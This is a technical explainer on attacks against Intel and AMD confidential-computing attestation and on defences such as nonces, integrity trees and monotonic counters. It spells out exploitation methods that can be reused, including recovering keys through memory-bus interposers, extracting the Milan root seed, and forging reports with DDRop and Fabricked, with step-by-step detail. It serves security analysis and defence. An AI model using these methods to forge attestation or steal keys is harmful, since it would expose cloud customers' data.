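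t = (h + r·x) / k

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *t*. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the equation and get the private key:

x = (t·k − h) / r

For example, take 23 as the prime, with *h* = 5, *r* = 3 and *t* = 18. An attacker who learns that *k* = 4 computes 18·4 − 5 = 67, which is 21 modulo 23. Dividing by 3 gives *x* = 7.

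The enclave processes *k* a few bits at a time and, for each group of bits, fetches the matching entry from a table. The table is short enough for an attacker to build a dictionary of its entries' ciphertexts. Chuang, Seto and colleagues matched the ciphertext of each fetched entry to an entry in the table, which revealed those bits of *k*. They needed only one signing operation to recover the signing key.

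The researchers needed administrator control as well as physical access. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, but the interposer could watch only one channel, so they changed the operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and needed a slower memory bus, which made them easier to notice. Being noticed would matter to a rogue technician in a data centre, but the owner of a machine doesn't need to hide the device.

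The researchers took the PCK from a machine with UpToDate status, Intel's highest rating. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report, because both technologies rely on the same Intel enclave. One of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate. They tested fifth-generation Xeon processors, and Intel lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected too. The forged CPU reports also let them pass off an NVIDIA GPU report from another computer as their own.

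TEE.fail did less damage to AMD's attestation. On a Zen 5 EPYC server, the researchers extracted a private key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. They didn't extract the VCEK, probably because the AMD Secure Processor signs reports itself, while Intel's signing enclaves run on the main processor and keep data in memory that an interposer can observe.

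Still, an AMD customer could lose the keys that protect their data. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying the server had AMD's Ciphertext Hiding enabled and OpenSSL's code was fully constant-time. Ciphertext Hiding keeps the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop a device attached to the memory bus from reading it. Constant-time code stops attackers from inferring secrets from how long a calculation takes, but doesn't help if they can recognise the values themselves.

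Developers can protect software by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data at every write. According to Intel, this uses extra storage, and adding randomness only once just makes the dictionary larger. The researchers recommend such countermeasures but expect them to add substantial overhead. Intel could presumably protect its own signing enclaves this way, but customers' programs would still be exposed. Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this by taking a private key from a blockchain network's enclave without using the stolen PCK. Intel has indicated that microcode can't change the encryption engine, so a full repair needs new hardware.

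### The dispute over physical attacks

Both companies still consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel declined to give WireTap a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, because it had stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues criticise how people use the products, but don't deny that the vendors published these limits. Server TEEs are designed for data centres whose operators keep attackers away from the hardware, yet many applications adopt TEEs precisely to avoid trusting an operator.

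The vendors' position is defensible for a guarded data centre. Ritual's employee describes the armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's, and considers it reasonable for most customers to rely on these protections. But a verifier can't tell from an UpToDate report whether a machine is protected this way. Intel suggests that platform owners identify which platform certificates they hold, so that customers can find out who controls a machine. This is sensible, but customers would have to collect evidence that ordinary attestation doesn't provide.

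### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

AMD can't use the same defence against the attack that Shen and Qin published in 2026. Using only software, they extracted the root seed *s*, from which an AMD chip derives all its versioned signing keys. The attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in the motherboard's flash memory, a level of control that confidential computing is supposed to withstand. The server's remote-management controller can provide that access without anyone opening the case.

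The attack begins with MilanLaunchy, which runs the attacker's code on the AMD Secure Processor. Milan's read-only boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware and then decrypts it. An attacker who can change the decryption key can therefore change the code that runs without invalidating the signature.

AMD disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021. It couldn't change the read-only code, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. A server's owner can still reinstall an old bootloader and carry out the attack. However, the hash chain limits the damage, because the old version's keys don't work against a verifier that requires a newer version.

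BadFuse, the other half of the attack, gets around the hash chain. The seed is in fuses, tiny components that the manufacturer sets permanently. Milan blocks software from reading these fuses after startup, as Shen and Qin confirmed, but it doesn't stop the bootloader from writing to them.

Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One is to replace the AMD public key that the chip uses to check firmware with the attacker's own. The attacker can then sign firmware labelled as version 255. Since T_255 is the seed itself, this firmware receives *s*. The other is to alter the fuses that hold the seed and deduce its original value from how the derived keys change.

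AMD versioned the key to protect against firmware rollback, but this protection fails for a chip whose seed has leaked. The attacker can sign reports that claim the latest patches while running old, vulnerable firmware, or without using an SEV-SNP machine at all. Switching to the alternative VLEK doesn't help cloud providers, because they deliver it to the chip over a channel that the VCEK secures. Since *s* never changes, a former owner or administrator who extracted it once can keep impersonating the chip.

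MilanLaunchy doesn't work on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which also check a hash of the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin ran their experiments on a Milan model, the EPYC 7413, so it is unclear whether later chips leave their fuses writable. The Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation chips share Milan's boot code but have no VCEK. The danger for their owners is that somebody could install malicious firmware before delivery.

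AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021, and says it isn't possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse separately in April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already public flaw.

The 2021 fix worked because a key from old firmware couldn't produce a key for new firmware, and BadFuse removes that barrier. MilanLaunchy therefore doesn't need to work on modern firmware if the chip's owner can temporarily install the old version. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, correctly places the fault in the firmware rather than in the key derivation, and notes that AMD had patched it. That distinction doesn't help a verifier decide whether to accept a Milan report. Since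 raising the minimum firmware version won't help either, the verifier can reject the whole generation or accept only chips whose history and location it trusts.

Intel has had a smaller scare over its own root keys. In August 2024, a researcher from the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted an SGX root provisioning key. Intel (2024) replied in *Intel SGX Key Disclosure Claim* that the key was still encrypted. In March 2026, a Positive Technologies researcher announced that he had extracted the key that decrypts it. Intel (2026) stated in *Potential Intel SGX Key Disclosure* that the issue affected only Gemini Lake, a line of Pentium and Celeron processors, and that the researcher had used machines without current fixes or recommended settings. Intel promised to update the data for those chips in its attestation service.

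### Revocation and TCB recovery

After a key leak, a chip maker can revoke a certificate, which tells verifiers to stop accepting the key it covers. If the leak came from a flaw that affects many machines, the usual response is TCB recovery: the company repairs the trusted computing base, moves machines to new keys and makes the repair visible in their reports. Several parties have to act:

1. The chip maker writes the fix, raises the version number and certifies the new keys.
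2. Motherboard manufacturers often have to include the fix in a BIOS update.
3. The operator installs the update and, in most cases, restarts the server.
4. The chip maker marks old versions as outdated, as Intel does, or verifiers raise their own minimum, as AMD's customers must.
5. Verifiers fetch the new data and enforce it, and relying parties replace any secrets that an attacker could have obtained in the meantime.

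To fix a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, AMD had to provide new microcode for all affected machines and new SEV firmware for some. Operators then had to update the BIOS and reboot before a customer could confirm the fix through an attestation report.

Recovery takes weeks or months. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* gives release dates for one set of fixes, from 10 November 2025 for its newest server chips to 15 December for some older ones. Operators could start testing and installing each update only after its release. The notice also says that a Milan update left the bootloader's version number unchanged, and it lists a separate "platform info bit" for each fix. A verifier who compares only version numbers could easily miss that update.

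Local copies of attestation data can add to the delay. Johnson and colleagues describe how cloud providers download certificates from Intel in bulk and serve them to their own machines, which keeps attestation working without a live connection to Intel. But a verifier that relies on a similar local copy of the revocation data won't learn of a revocation until somebody refreshes the copy.

How much recovery achieves depends on which secret has leaked:

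| Stolen secret | What the thief can forge | What stops the forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation key or PCK | Reports from one machine at the versions it had when the theft took place | Revoking its certificate or requiring newer versions |
| AMD VCEK | Reports from one chip at one set of firmware versions | Requiring newer versions or blocking the chip ID |
| AMD root seed | Reports from one chip at any released version | Blocking the chip ID |
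| Intel root provisioning key | Reports from one machine at any version that Intel certifies | Revoking or blocking the machine |

Requiring newer versions works well after a software flaw, because the update fixes the flaw and an attacker can't derive the new key from the old one. It works poorly against an interposer, because the server's owner can attach it again after the update and steal the new PCK too.

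Intel servers with several processors can be hard to block individually because their owners can reset their keys. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors in such a server share root keys, which are generated at random, and that the owner can delete these keys and register the server with Intel again. According to the post by Ritual's employee, this reset creates a new platform identity. It helps an honest owner whose key has leaked, but a dishonest owner could use it to evade a blocklist that contains only the old identity. Intel could in principle recognise the processors when the server registers again.

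All of these measures also depend on someone discovering the theft. WireTap and TEE.fail became public because researchers reported them, but a criminal would keep quiet. A stolen key produces the same kind of signature as the genuine chip, and the machine keeps its UpToDate status. A verification service might notice one chip ID in two cities at once, but a careful thief can avoid this by using the key in one place at a time.

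A Ritual employee suggests that a government could obtain root keys without physical access to a machine by secretly ordering a chip maker to hand over the ones it keeps, though he describes this as speculative. The Hacker News reported in 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a passive interposer doesn't change the data in memory and leaves no trace in the reports.

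## Making genuine hardware sign a false report

An attacker can forge a report without learning the signing key. The chip measures a virtual machine when the machine starts, and keeps the result in ordinary server memory until someone asks for a report. AMD's secure processor stores it in a 4 KB "guest context page", and Intel's TDX module uses a similar control structure. The measurement takes up 48 bytes, and anyone who can overwrite them in the right way gets a report with a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and a false measurement.

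Intel and AMD encrypt these structures and stop the hypervisor from writing to them. Researchers have got past both protections, some with a device on the memory bus and some by reconfiguring the chip from software.

### Why stale data still decrypts

Server memory encryption lacks freshness, the guarantee that reading an address returns the last value written there. The decrypted value depends only on the key, the address and the ciphertext, none of which depends on when the data was written. In the earlier example, "no" at address 9000 encrypted to 04C2 and "yes" to A71E. If the program changes "no" to "yes", an attacker can change the answer back to "no" by restoring 04C2 or by stopping A71E from reaching memory. The processor decrypts the old value without an error. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that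 the latest line is missing.

This makes encryption a weak defence for a measurement. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows why on AMD's chips. An attacker launches an approved virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement. The attacker then launches a backdoored machine with its guest context page at the same address and pastes the copy in. The copy decrypts to the approved measurement because the encryption has no integrity check and its key stays the same until the server restarts. The attacker never has to decrypt anything, so only the write protection prevents the attack.

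Attacks of this kind don't always need extra hardware. *CacheWarp* (2024) had already made SEV-SNP machines lose selected memory writes, using a processor instruction that discards cached data before it reaches memory.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

The processor protects memory by address. If two addresses lead to the same memory cells and only one is protected, an attacker can reach the protected page through the other, which is called an alias.

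BadRAM created aliases by making a memory module report a false size to the processor. As Schlüter and colleagues note, SEV-SNP didn't check for these aliases, so attackers could bypass its write protection and forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases when the server starts.

Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, got around that fix with an interposer that costs less than $50. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so the firmware's check finds no alias. Flipping a switch later makes it redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls, according to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The researchers could read and write SGX enclave memory at will and falsified SEV-SNP attestation, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment.

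Intel recommended its cryptographic integrity mode, which stores a short keyed tag with each block of memory, as additional protection against aliases. That mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Intel describes Battering RAM as specific to third-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory. Owners of the servers that the researchers broke would have to replace them to get the mode.

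### DDRop

The newer servers use DDR5, whose redesigned command bus makes this kind of aliasing impractical. DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, drops memory writes instead. Its interposer causes an error on the command bus and blocks the signal that would report it. The memory module discards the write and keeps the old contents, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

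According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The $159 parts cost assumes a batch of ten and excludes labour and development. The team has published the board designs and attack code, so the next attacker won't have to pay for development. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker must also control the hypervisor, but doesn't need a bug in the victim's software.

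On TDX, the researchers used the lost writes to take over a page table, which translates the addresses a virtual machine uses into physical locations in memory. An ordinary hypervisor manages page tables, but a hostile one could use them to point a virtual machine at the wrong memory. The TDX module therefore manages a protected set of page tables and encrypts them with the virtual machine's own key.

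The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine of their own and arranges for a chosen piece of memory to contain old ciphertext that decrypts, under that machine's key, to useful page-table entries.
2. The hypervisor gives this memory to the TDX module for a new page table.
3. The TDX module writes empty entries to clear it, and the interposer drops those writes.
4. The module now treats the attacker's entries as its own, and they let the rogue machine access any physical address in the server.

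De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. They then used it in two ways.

One was the forgery described in the first section, in which the TDX module signs a false launch measurement for the rogue machine. The machine's control structure uses the same key as its page tables, so the rogue machine can write readable values directly into it. Checking the runtime registers (RTMRs) as well wouldn't expose this forgery, because software inside the virtual machine supplies their values, and the verifier trusts that software only because of the launch measurement. A backdoored machine could supply the same values as the approved one.

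The other attack targets a customer's machine that is already running. TDX has a debug mode in which the hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory, and a production machine keeps it off. The victim's control structure uses a different key, which the attacker doesn't have. Anything the rogue machine writes there decrypts to noise for the TDX module, but the debug setting is a single bit, so random noise turns it on half the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance of success within *n* attempts is

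P = 1 − (1/2)^n

The chance of success is 75% after two attempts and 99.9% after ten. The hypervisor then copies the victim's memory in plaintext and puts the original ciphertext back. The customer's report correctly showed that debug mode was off when the chip signed it, and a new report after the attack would also show it off.

Both attacks work in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. Cryptographic integrity stops the attack on the victim, because the processor rejects data written under another machine's key. It doesn't stop the forged measurement, because every write in that attack uses the attacker's own key. The tags also can't reveal a dropped write, because the old data still matches its old tag. If a provider turns on cryptographic integrity, a genuine machine is better protected, but the customer still can't be sure that the machine they were given is genuine.

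DDRop also makes software protected by AMD SEV-SNP and Intel's server version of SGX accept stale data. The DDRop paper reports forged attestation only for TDX. This shouldn't reassure AMD's customers much, because Battering RAM had already falsified SEV-SNP attestation on DDR4.

The team informed Intel and AMD before publication. Both companies already considered physical attacks out of scope.

### False reports from AMD chips without an interposer

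Researchers at ETH Zurich found four other attacks, all from 2026, that use only software and devices the server's operator already controls. AMD therefore can't rule them out of scope as physical attacks. Three of the four, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, produced false reports.

A modern AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric. According to XCA, the researchers' website, AMD designed this network for computers whose BIOS and hypervisor are trustworthy. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but they can still change parts of the network's configuration. The secure processor sends its memory writes across this network and proceeds as if they arrived.

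The most important of these writes set up the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each page of memory and which the processor checks before allowing an access. This check stops the hypervisor from overwriting a guest context page. The RMP must also protect itself, since it is stored in the same memory.

In Fabricked, the attacker uses a modified BIOS to leave the network's routing unlocked, and the hypervisor then diverts the writes that should initialise the RMP. The secure processor finishes without an error, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there. The hypervisor can then edit the table and swap measurements as described earlier. The forgery worked every time Schlüter and colleagues tried it on a Zen 5 server. They blame two faults: the secure processor's firmware never checked that the routing was locked, and when the secure processor accessed memory,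 the network applied the routing rules for devices before those for memory.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* acknowledges the missing check and rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. The score assumes a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. It seems too low, because the researchers also used Fabricked to turn on debug mode, which let the hypervisor read all of a victim's memory.

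*Mior* targets the same table in a different way. Its inventors believe that the secure processor reads the table back to check it, so they diverted the traffic to a graphics card that could return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that switching on debug mode worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the reports for a malicious virtual machine described a harmless one. Both tests worked with Ciphertext Hiding turned on, and the fix for Fabricked doesn't prevent them. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

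In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) disabled one of the units that enforce the RMP, leaving the RMP itself intact. They tricked the secure processor, which has the highest privileges on the chip, into writing to the chip's control registers instead of memory. This switched off the SEV-SNP checks on attached devices, so an ordinary gaming graphics card could overwrite a guest context page. Disabling the checks took about 133 milliseconds, once per boot, and each forged measurement then took about one millisecond. Their debug attack succeeded in all 100,000 runs and needed 2.04 attempts on average, close to the two expected if each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

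*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed a setting so that the secure processor no longer saw recent data in the main cores' caches. The secure processor then worked with old values from memory, and the main cores could later overwrite what it had written. The attack used this to create a second guest context page, with debug mode on, for a machine that had already passed attestation. It did not swap a measurement, but the forged page is the one that contains the measurement, so a false report may well be possible.

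AMD and the researchers disagree about how practical Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* argues that exploitation depends on a race condition and precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde describe their debug attack as deterministic, with a 100% success rate. Their working demonstration is better evidence than AMD's estimate of difficulty, particularly as the attacker controls the hypervisor and can pause the victim.

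| Attack | What the attacker needs | Processors tested | False report demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | Yes |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor and an attached device | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Yes |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | Zen 5 | Yes |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | No |

Untested processor generations may also be vulnerable. Mior's inventors consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but had no suitable motherboards to test them. AMD (2026) lists a BreakFAST fix for the EPYC 7003 series (Zen 3), though the BreakFAST researchers tested only later chips.

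Firmware can fix these flaws, but not DDRop. Schlüter and colleagues propose that the secure processor start SEV-SNP only after it has locked the routing and rebuilt its own map of memory. For BreakFAST, Giersfeld and colleagues recommend locking the addresses of the chip's internal components before any untrusted code runs, and having the secure processor handle routine requests with lower privileges.

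AMD's bulletin on BreakFAST lists the version numbers that a verifier can look for in a report. The versioned key makes this check reliable, except on a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked.

Researchers have reported no comparable series of findings about Intel's TDX, but this is only weak evidence that TDX is safer. Fabricked targeted AMD partly because AMD publishes much of its code, whereas Intel's configuration checks are proprietary and undocumented. Google's Project Zero reviewed TDX for attacks by a malicious BIOS and found no weakness of this kind, but it complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

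### Counters and integrity trees

To detect stale memory, the processor has to remember something about its latest write. It can give each block of memory a counter *v*, increase the counter at every write, and store a tag with the data:

T = MAC_K(a, C, v)

Here *a* is the address, *C* is the ciphertext and *K* is a secret key. Suppose the processor has just written version 7 of a block and an interposer drops the write, so the memory still holds version 6 and its tag. On the next read, the processor computes the tag with *v* = 7, finds that it doesn't match the stored tag and stops.

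This works only if the attacker can't also restore the old counter. Keeping every counter inside the processor would prevent that, but there are far too many. One terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so at eight bytes per counter, the processor would need 128 GB of internal storage.

Intel's older SGX chips solved this with the tree of counters described earlier, called an integrity tree, which keeps only its top level inside the processor and the rest in ordinary memory. Each 64-byte block of the tree holds eight counters and has a counter of its own, stored in the level above.

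The storage for the tree grows in proportion to the memory *M*:

M/8 + M/64 + M/512 + … ≈ M/7

The tree therefore takes about 73 MB for 512 MB of protected memory, and about 146 GB for a terabyte. The tags also need space, unless the designer can fit them into the spare bits server memory has for correcting errors.

Traffic grows more slowly, because it depends on the number of levels. If the processor has room for 4,096 counters at the top, a 512 MB tree needs four levels in ordinary memory and a one-terabyte tree needs eight. With eight levels, a single read causes eight more in the worst case. A write takes even more work, because the processor has to update the counters at every level. Caching helps, because the processor can stop at the first counter it has already checked and kept. But a program that reads scattered addresses across hundreds of gigabytes will often need counters that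 aren't in the cache.

These overheads were tolerable for the small protected regions in Intel's PC chips, but they led Intel to drop the tree on servers. An AI workload with a large model in memory is close to the worst case for a tree, at least for the part that runs on the CPU.

A tree that checks freshness would stop DDRop and Battering RAM, but it would accept the data in Fabricked and BreakFAST. In Fabricked, the secure processor's write never reaches the memory controller, so the hypervisor's old table is still the latest data that the controller stored. In BreakFAST, the graphics card makes a new write that the chip should have blocked.

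Chip makers could protect the measurements alone with much less overhead. A thousand 48-byte measurements would fit into 48 KB of storage inside the processor, where neither interposers nor graphics cards could reach them. The attacker could then no longer swap a measurement, but could still try to alter the approved software after launch. The fix would therefore have to cover the page tables too, and customers' data would still lack freshness.

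*SecDDR* (2022) proposes to avoid the tree by securing the connection between the processor and the memory module. The two would share a secret key and a counter, and use them to protect the tag sent with each transfer. If an interposer dropped or repeated a transfer, their counters would no longer match. The slowdown is small and comes mainly from some extra latency and slightly longer writes.

However, the scheme needs new memory modules with built-in trusted logic. The processor would have to attest each module before using it, and the memory's manufacturer or a third party would have to certify the module's key. This adds another company to the trusted computing base and another set of keys that somebody could steal. The scheme would also have to become an industry standard before cloud providers could buy such modules from more than one supplier.

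Neither Intel's nor AMD's published response to the interposer attacks includes a plan to restore freshness. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity, which a rogue machine with DDRop can still bypass, and AMD has ruled out any mitigations for interposers.

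## Replay and rollback: reports and state that are out of date

A verifier can be misled without any forgery, because a statement that was true when the chip signed it may have since become false. A verifier's token, a launch measurement or a file that a program saved before it restarted can also be out of date.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch markers

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, compares three ways to judge the age of a report. In the first, the attester signs the current time together with the measurements, and the verifier accepts the report if

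t_check − t_sign < L

Here *L* is the greatest age that the verifier tolerates, plus an allowance for the difference between the two clocks. Using timestamps needs no extra messages. But many TEEs have to rely on an outside clock, which the operator can change. On Monday, an operator can set the clock to Friday and get a report from clean software that will look fresh on Friday.

A nonce avoids the need for synchronised clocks, but the verifier has to send a message first and remember each nonce until the answer arrives. The nonce must also be unpredictable. The four-digit nonce in the toy exchange would be useless, because the operator could have the chip sign all 10,000 possible values while the approved software was running, and save the answers. A random 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, which makes this attack impractical unless the verifier's random number generator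 is faulty. Google Cloud requires nonces of at least 10 bytes.

The third method uses epoch markers, values that a central service broadcasts at intervals. Every attester includes the latest marker in its reports, so one broadcast can serve thousands of machines and the verifier only has to remember the last few markers. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) calls this service the "Epoch Bell". The standard is still a draft, and its July 2026 revision (IETF, *Epoch Markers*, 2026) also allows a marker to serve as the nonce in an ordinary challenge.

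The service should sign the markers, because an attacker who can alter them can make everyone treat an old time as the current one. Numbering the markers exposes any that go missing or arrive out of order. Neither measure stops an attacker on the network from delaying the markers, and a verifier that receives them an hour late will accept an hour-old report as current.

| Method | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
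|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Keeping clocks synchronised | The attester's clock and its own |
| Nonce | An extra round trip and a record of each open request | Its own random numbers |
| Epoch marker | Running a broadcast service | The service and the prompt delivery of its markers |

Nonces are the safest default when the two sides can exchange messages. The attester can also report how old each value was when it signed the report, and the verifier can add that to the time since it sent the nonce. The verifier then has to trust the attester to measure intervals correctly.

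Developers can also put the nonce in the wrong place. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* (2025) describes this problem in the company's toolkit for governing AI agents. The nonce in the toolkit's handshake tied each response to a challenge but didn't prove that the evidence inside the response was fresh.

### Reports made before the connection

Some forms of attested TLS put the report in the server's certificate. The server gets a report with its public key's hash in *d* and builds the certificate before any client connects. This is convenient because TLS software already exchanges certificates, and one report can serve every client. But the report can't contain a client's nonce, because no client has sent one yet.

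Suppose the server makes its certificate at 9:00, and at 11:00 an attacker exploits a bug in the server's software and copies the private connection key. The attacker can now answer connections from a laptop using the stolen key and the 9:00 report, without needing the chip's attestation key. The client finds an approved measurement in the report and a public key that matches *d*.

Sardar cites an analysis of Intel's RA-TLS protocol as showing how replaying stale evidence can expose confidential data. He recommends attestation after the TLS handshake. The client sends a nonce over the new connection, and the server returns a report that covers both the nonce and a value derived from that connection's secrets. An attacker who has only an old certificate can't produce such a report. This approach takes longer because the server has to produce a report for every connection.

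A returning client may reuse an old attestation check, because TLS lets it resume an earlier session without a full handshake and the resumed session relies on the original report. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. It advises operators to disable resumption, limit it to the interval between attestations, or make the client repeat the check. It also requires them to reject "early data", which a client sends before the handshake finishes, because anyone who records it can resend it.

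### Tokens that outlive the facts

In the passport arrangement, the relying party sees only the verifier's signed token, which remains valid until it expires. Microsoft Azure Attestation tokens last eight hours, and customers can't change this. Google Cloud's sample token lasts one hour.

Suppose a machine passes attestation at 9:00 and receives an eight-hour token. If an attacker takes over the machine at 9:05, they can use the token for the remaining 7 hours and 55 minutes. A key server that checks only the signature and expiry time would still release a decryption key at 16:59. With a one-hour token, the attacker would have 55 minutes. If a break-in is equally likely at any moment in the token's lifetime, the attacker gets half that lifetime on average, which is four hours for the eight-hour token and 30 minutes for the one-hour token.

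The exposure can also outlast the token. A relying party that checks the token only when a connection opens might accept it at 16:59 and keep sending data all night. The IETF document therefore warns relying parties not to keep using a result after it expires.

Azure's local copies of Intel's revocation data can add to the delay. If a copy is *n* hours out of date when the service issues a token, a relying party could accept a machine for up to *n* + 8 hours after Intel revokes it.

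Shorter lifetimes reduce all of these delays but add work for the verifier. A relying party can also require a token that contains its own nonce. Google supports this, but the relying party must remember to compare the nonce. Spina and colleagues cancel every outstanding result for a machine as soon as it fails a check. This works only if the relying party learns of the failure, which it won't if it checks tokens offline.

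A new token also helps only if the break-in changes something in the report. If the report covers only the launch, the verifier will issue the compromised machine another token at 17:00.

### Changes after measurement

A machine can change immediately after it signs a report, so no freshness method can guarantee that the report is still accurate when someone relies on it. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

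Runtime measurement narrows the gap. Linux can hash each program and library as it loads and add the hash *m* to a protected register:

R_new = H(R_old, m)

Software can add entries to the register but can't remove them, so malware that runs from a file and deletes itself before the next check still leaves its hash there. But code that an attacker injects directly into a running program leaves no entry. Spina and colleagues warn that scripts and code generated at runtime may also escape measurement, which matters for AI services because developers often write them in Python.

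Other checks inspect the machine's current state, for example by hashing the kernel's system call table or listing kernel modules, processes and network connections. They can catch malware that the loading record missed, but only if they run while it is present.

Suppose a check runs every 60 seconds and the malware needs 10 seconds to copy a key and remove itself. If it starts at a random moment, a check catches it one time in six. If it knows the schedule, it can start just after a check and never get caught. Checks at random times, averaging one a minute, would catch it with probability

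1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%

Even this assumes that the malware can't detect the start of a check and hide. Hiding is harder for the malware if the checking software runs at a higher privilege level than the customer's operating system, which AMD's chips allow.

### Continuous attestation and the lying publisher

The MITRE draft runs such checks continuously, every 60 seconds by default. An "appraiser" inside or next to the TEE compares the measurements with the reference values and decides whether the machine passes. A "publisher" sends the results to the customer's "validator", which can cut off access to keys or data. The raw measurements stay inside, which protects privacy and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel memory every minute.

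The protocol has several protections against old results:

1. Each result carries a number that increases every time. The validator rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it saw.
2. The publisher signs the machine's identity, the result, the number and the time. An attestation report vouches for its signing key.
3. A validator that asks for the current status can include a nonce, which the signed answer must contain.
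4. If results stop arriving for two intervals, the validator stops trusting the machine.
5. A restart resets the numbering and cancels all earlier trust, so the machine has to go through attestation again.

For example, result 41, a pass, arrives at 10:00:00. An attacker breaks in one second later, and the check at 10:01:00 detects the break-in and produces result 42, a failure. If the attacker sends result 41 again, the validator rejects the repeated number. If the attacker blocks result 42, the validator stops trusting the machine at 10:02:00. The attacker therefore has at most just under two minutes, compared with almost eight hours under the Azure token. This limit applies only to attacks the checks can detect.

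A compromised publisher could suppress failures, resend old passes or alter results. Spina and colleagues propose three defenses. The publisher forwards evidence signed inside the TEE and doesn't hold the keys needed to forge it. The validator treats silence from the publisher as a failure. A public log that nobody can edit records the results, so a mismatch would reveal that the publisher had misreported them.

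These answers depend on details that an implementer could easily get wrong. If the validator checks only the publisher's signature, a compromised publisher can sign "pass" with the next number. The validator also needs to check the appraiser's signature, which must cover both the number and the result. The validator must run the timer for silence itself, because a dishonest publisher won't report its own silence. A lie can be detected from the log only if somebody other than the publisher writes to it, and even then it may be detected only after the customer has sent the data.

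The checks miss some attacks. An attacker can use Linux's tracing features to redirect kernel functions without changing the system-call table or the list of modules. Changing a single value in memory, such as the one that marks a user as an administrator, won't trigger the checks either. The draft requires operators to disclose gaps in their kernel monitoring, so customers should ask for that list before relying on repeated passing results.

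### Restoring old data

A program in a TEE loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so it has to save any data it will need later on an ordinary disk. It encrypts, or "seals", the data with a key that depends on the chip and the program. The operator can't read or alter the sealed data, but can replace it with an older copy, which the program decrypts without an error. A fresh attestation report doesn't reveal the switch, because it identifies the program and not the file the program has loaded. AMD's versioned key doesn't help either, since it protects only against old firmware.

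*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, gives the example of a service that the messaging app Signal runs to let users recover their keys with a short PIN. The service saves a count of wrong guesses and stops accepting guesses after too many. A malicious cloud provider could make some guesses, crash the service, restore the old count and guess again. If the limit were ten guesses and the PIN had four digits, the provider would need at most 1,000 rounds to find the PIN.

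Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rollbaccine* that a running program can detect old data by keeping a record in memory. A crash erases that record, so the program can't then distinguish an attack from an ordinary restart.

The classic remedy for rollback is a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware whose value can only increase. The program raises the counter whenever it saves its state, and seals the new value with the data. When it restarts, it compares the sealed value with the counter. If the sealed value is 7 and the counter is at 9, someone has restored an old copy.

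Hardware counters are slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports that SGX's counters allow at most 20 increments a second and wear out with use. A database that needed an increment for each of 1,000 updates would wait at least 50 seconds. *CRISP* (2024) reports similar problems with security chips (TPMs) and prefers a counter in flash storage because it is faster and lasts longer. Cloud customers may not have the choice, since no hardware counters are available for SGX in the cloud.

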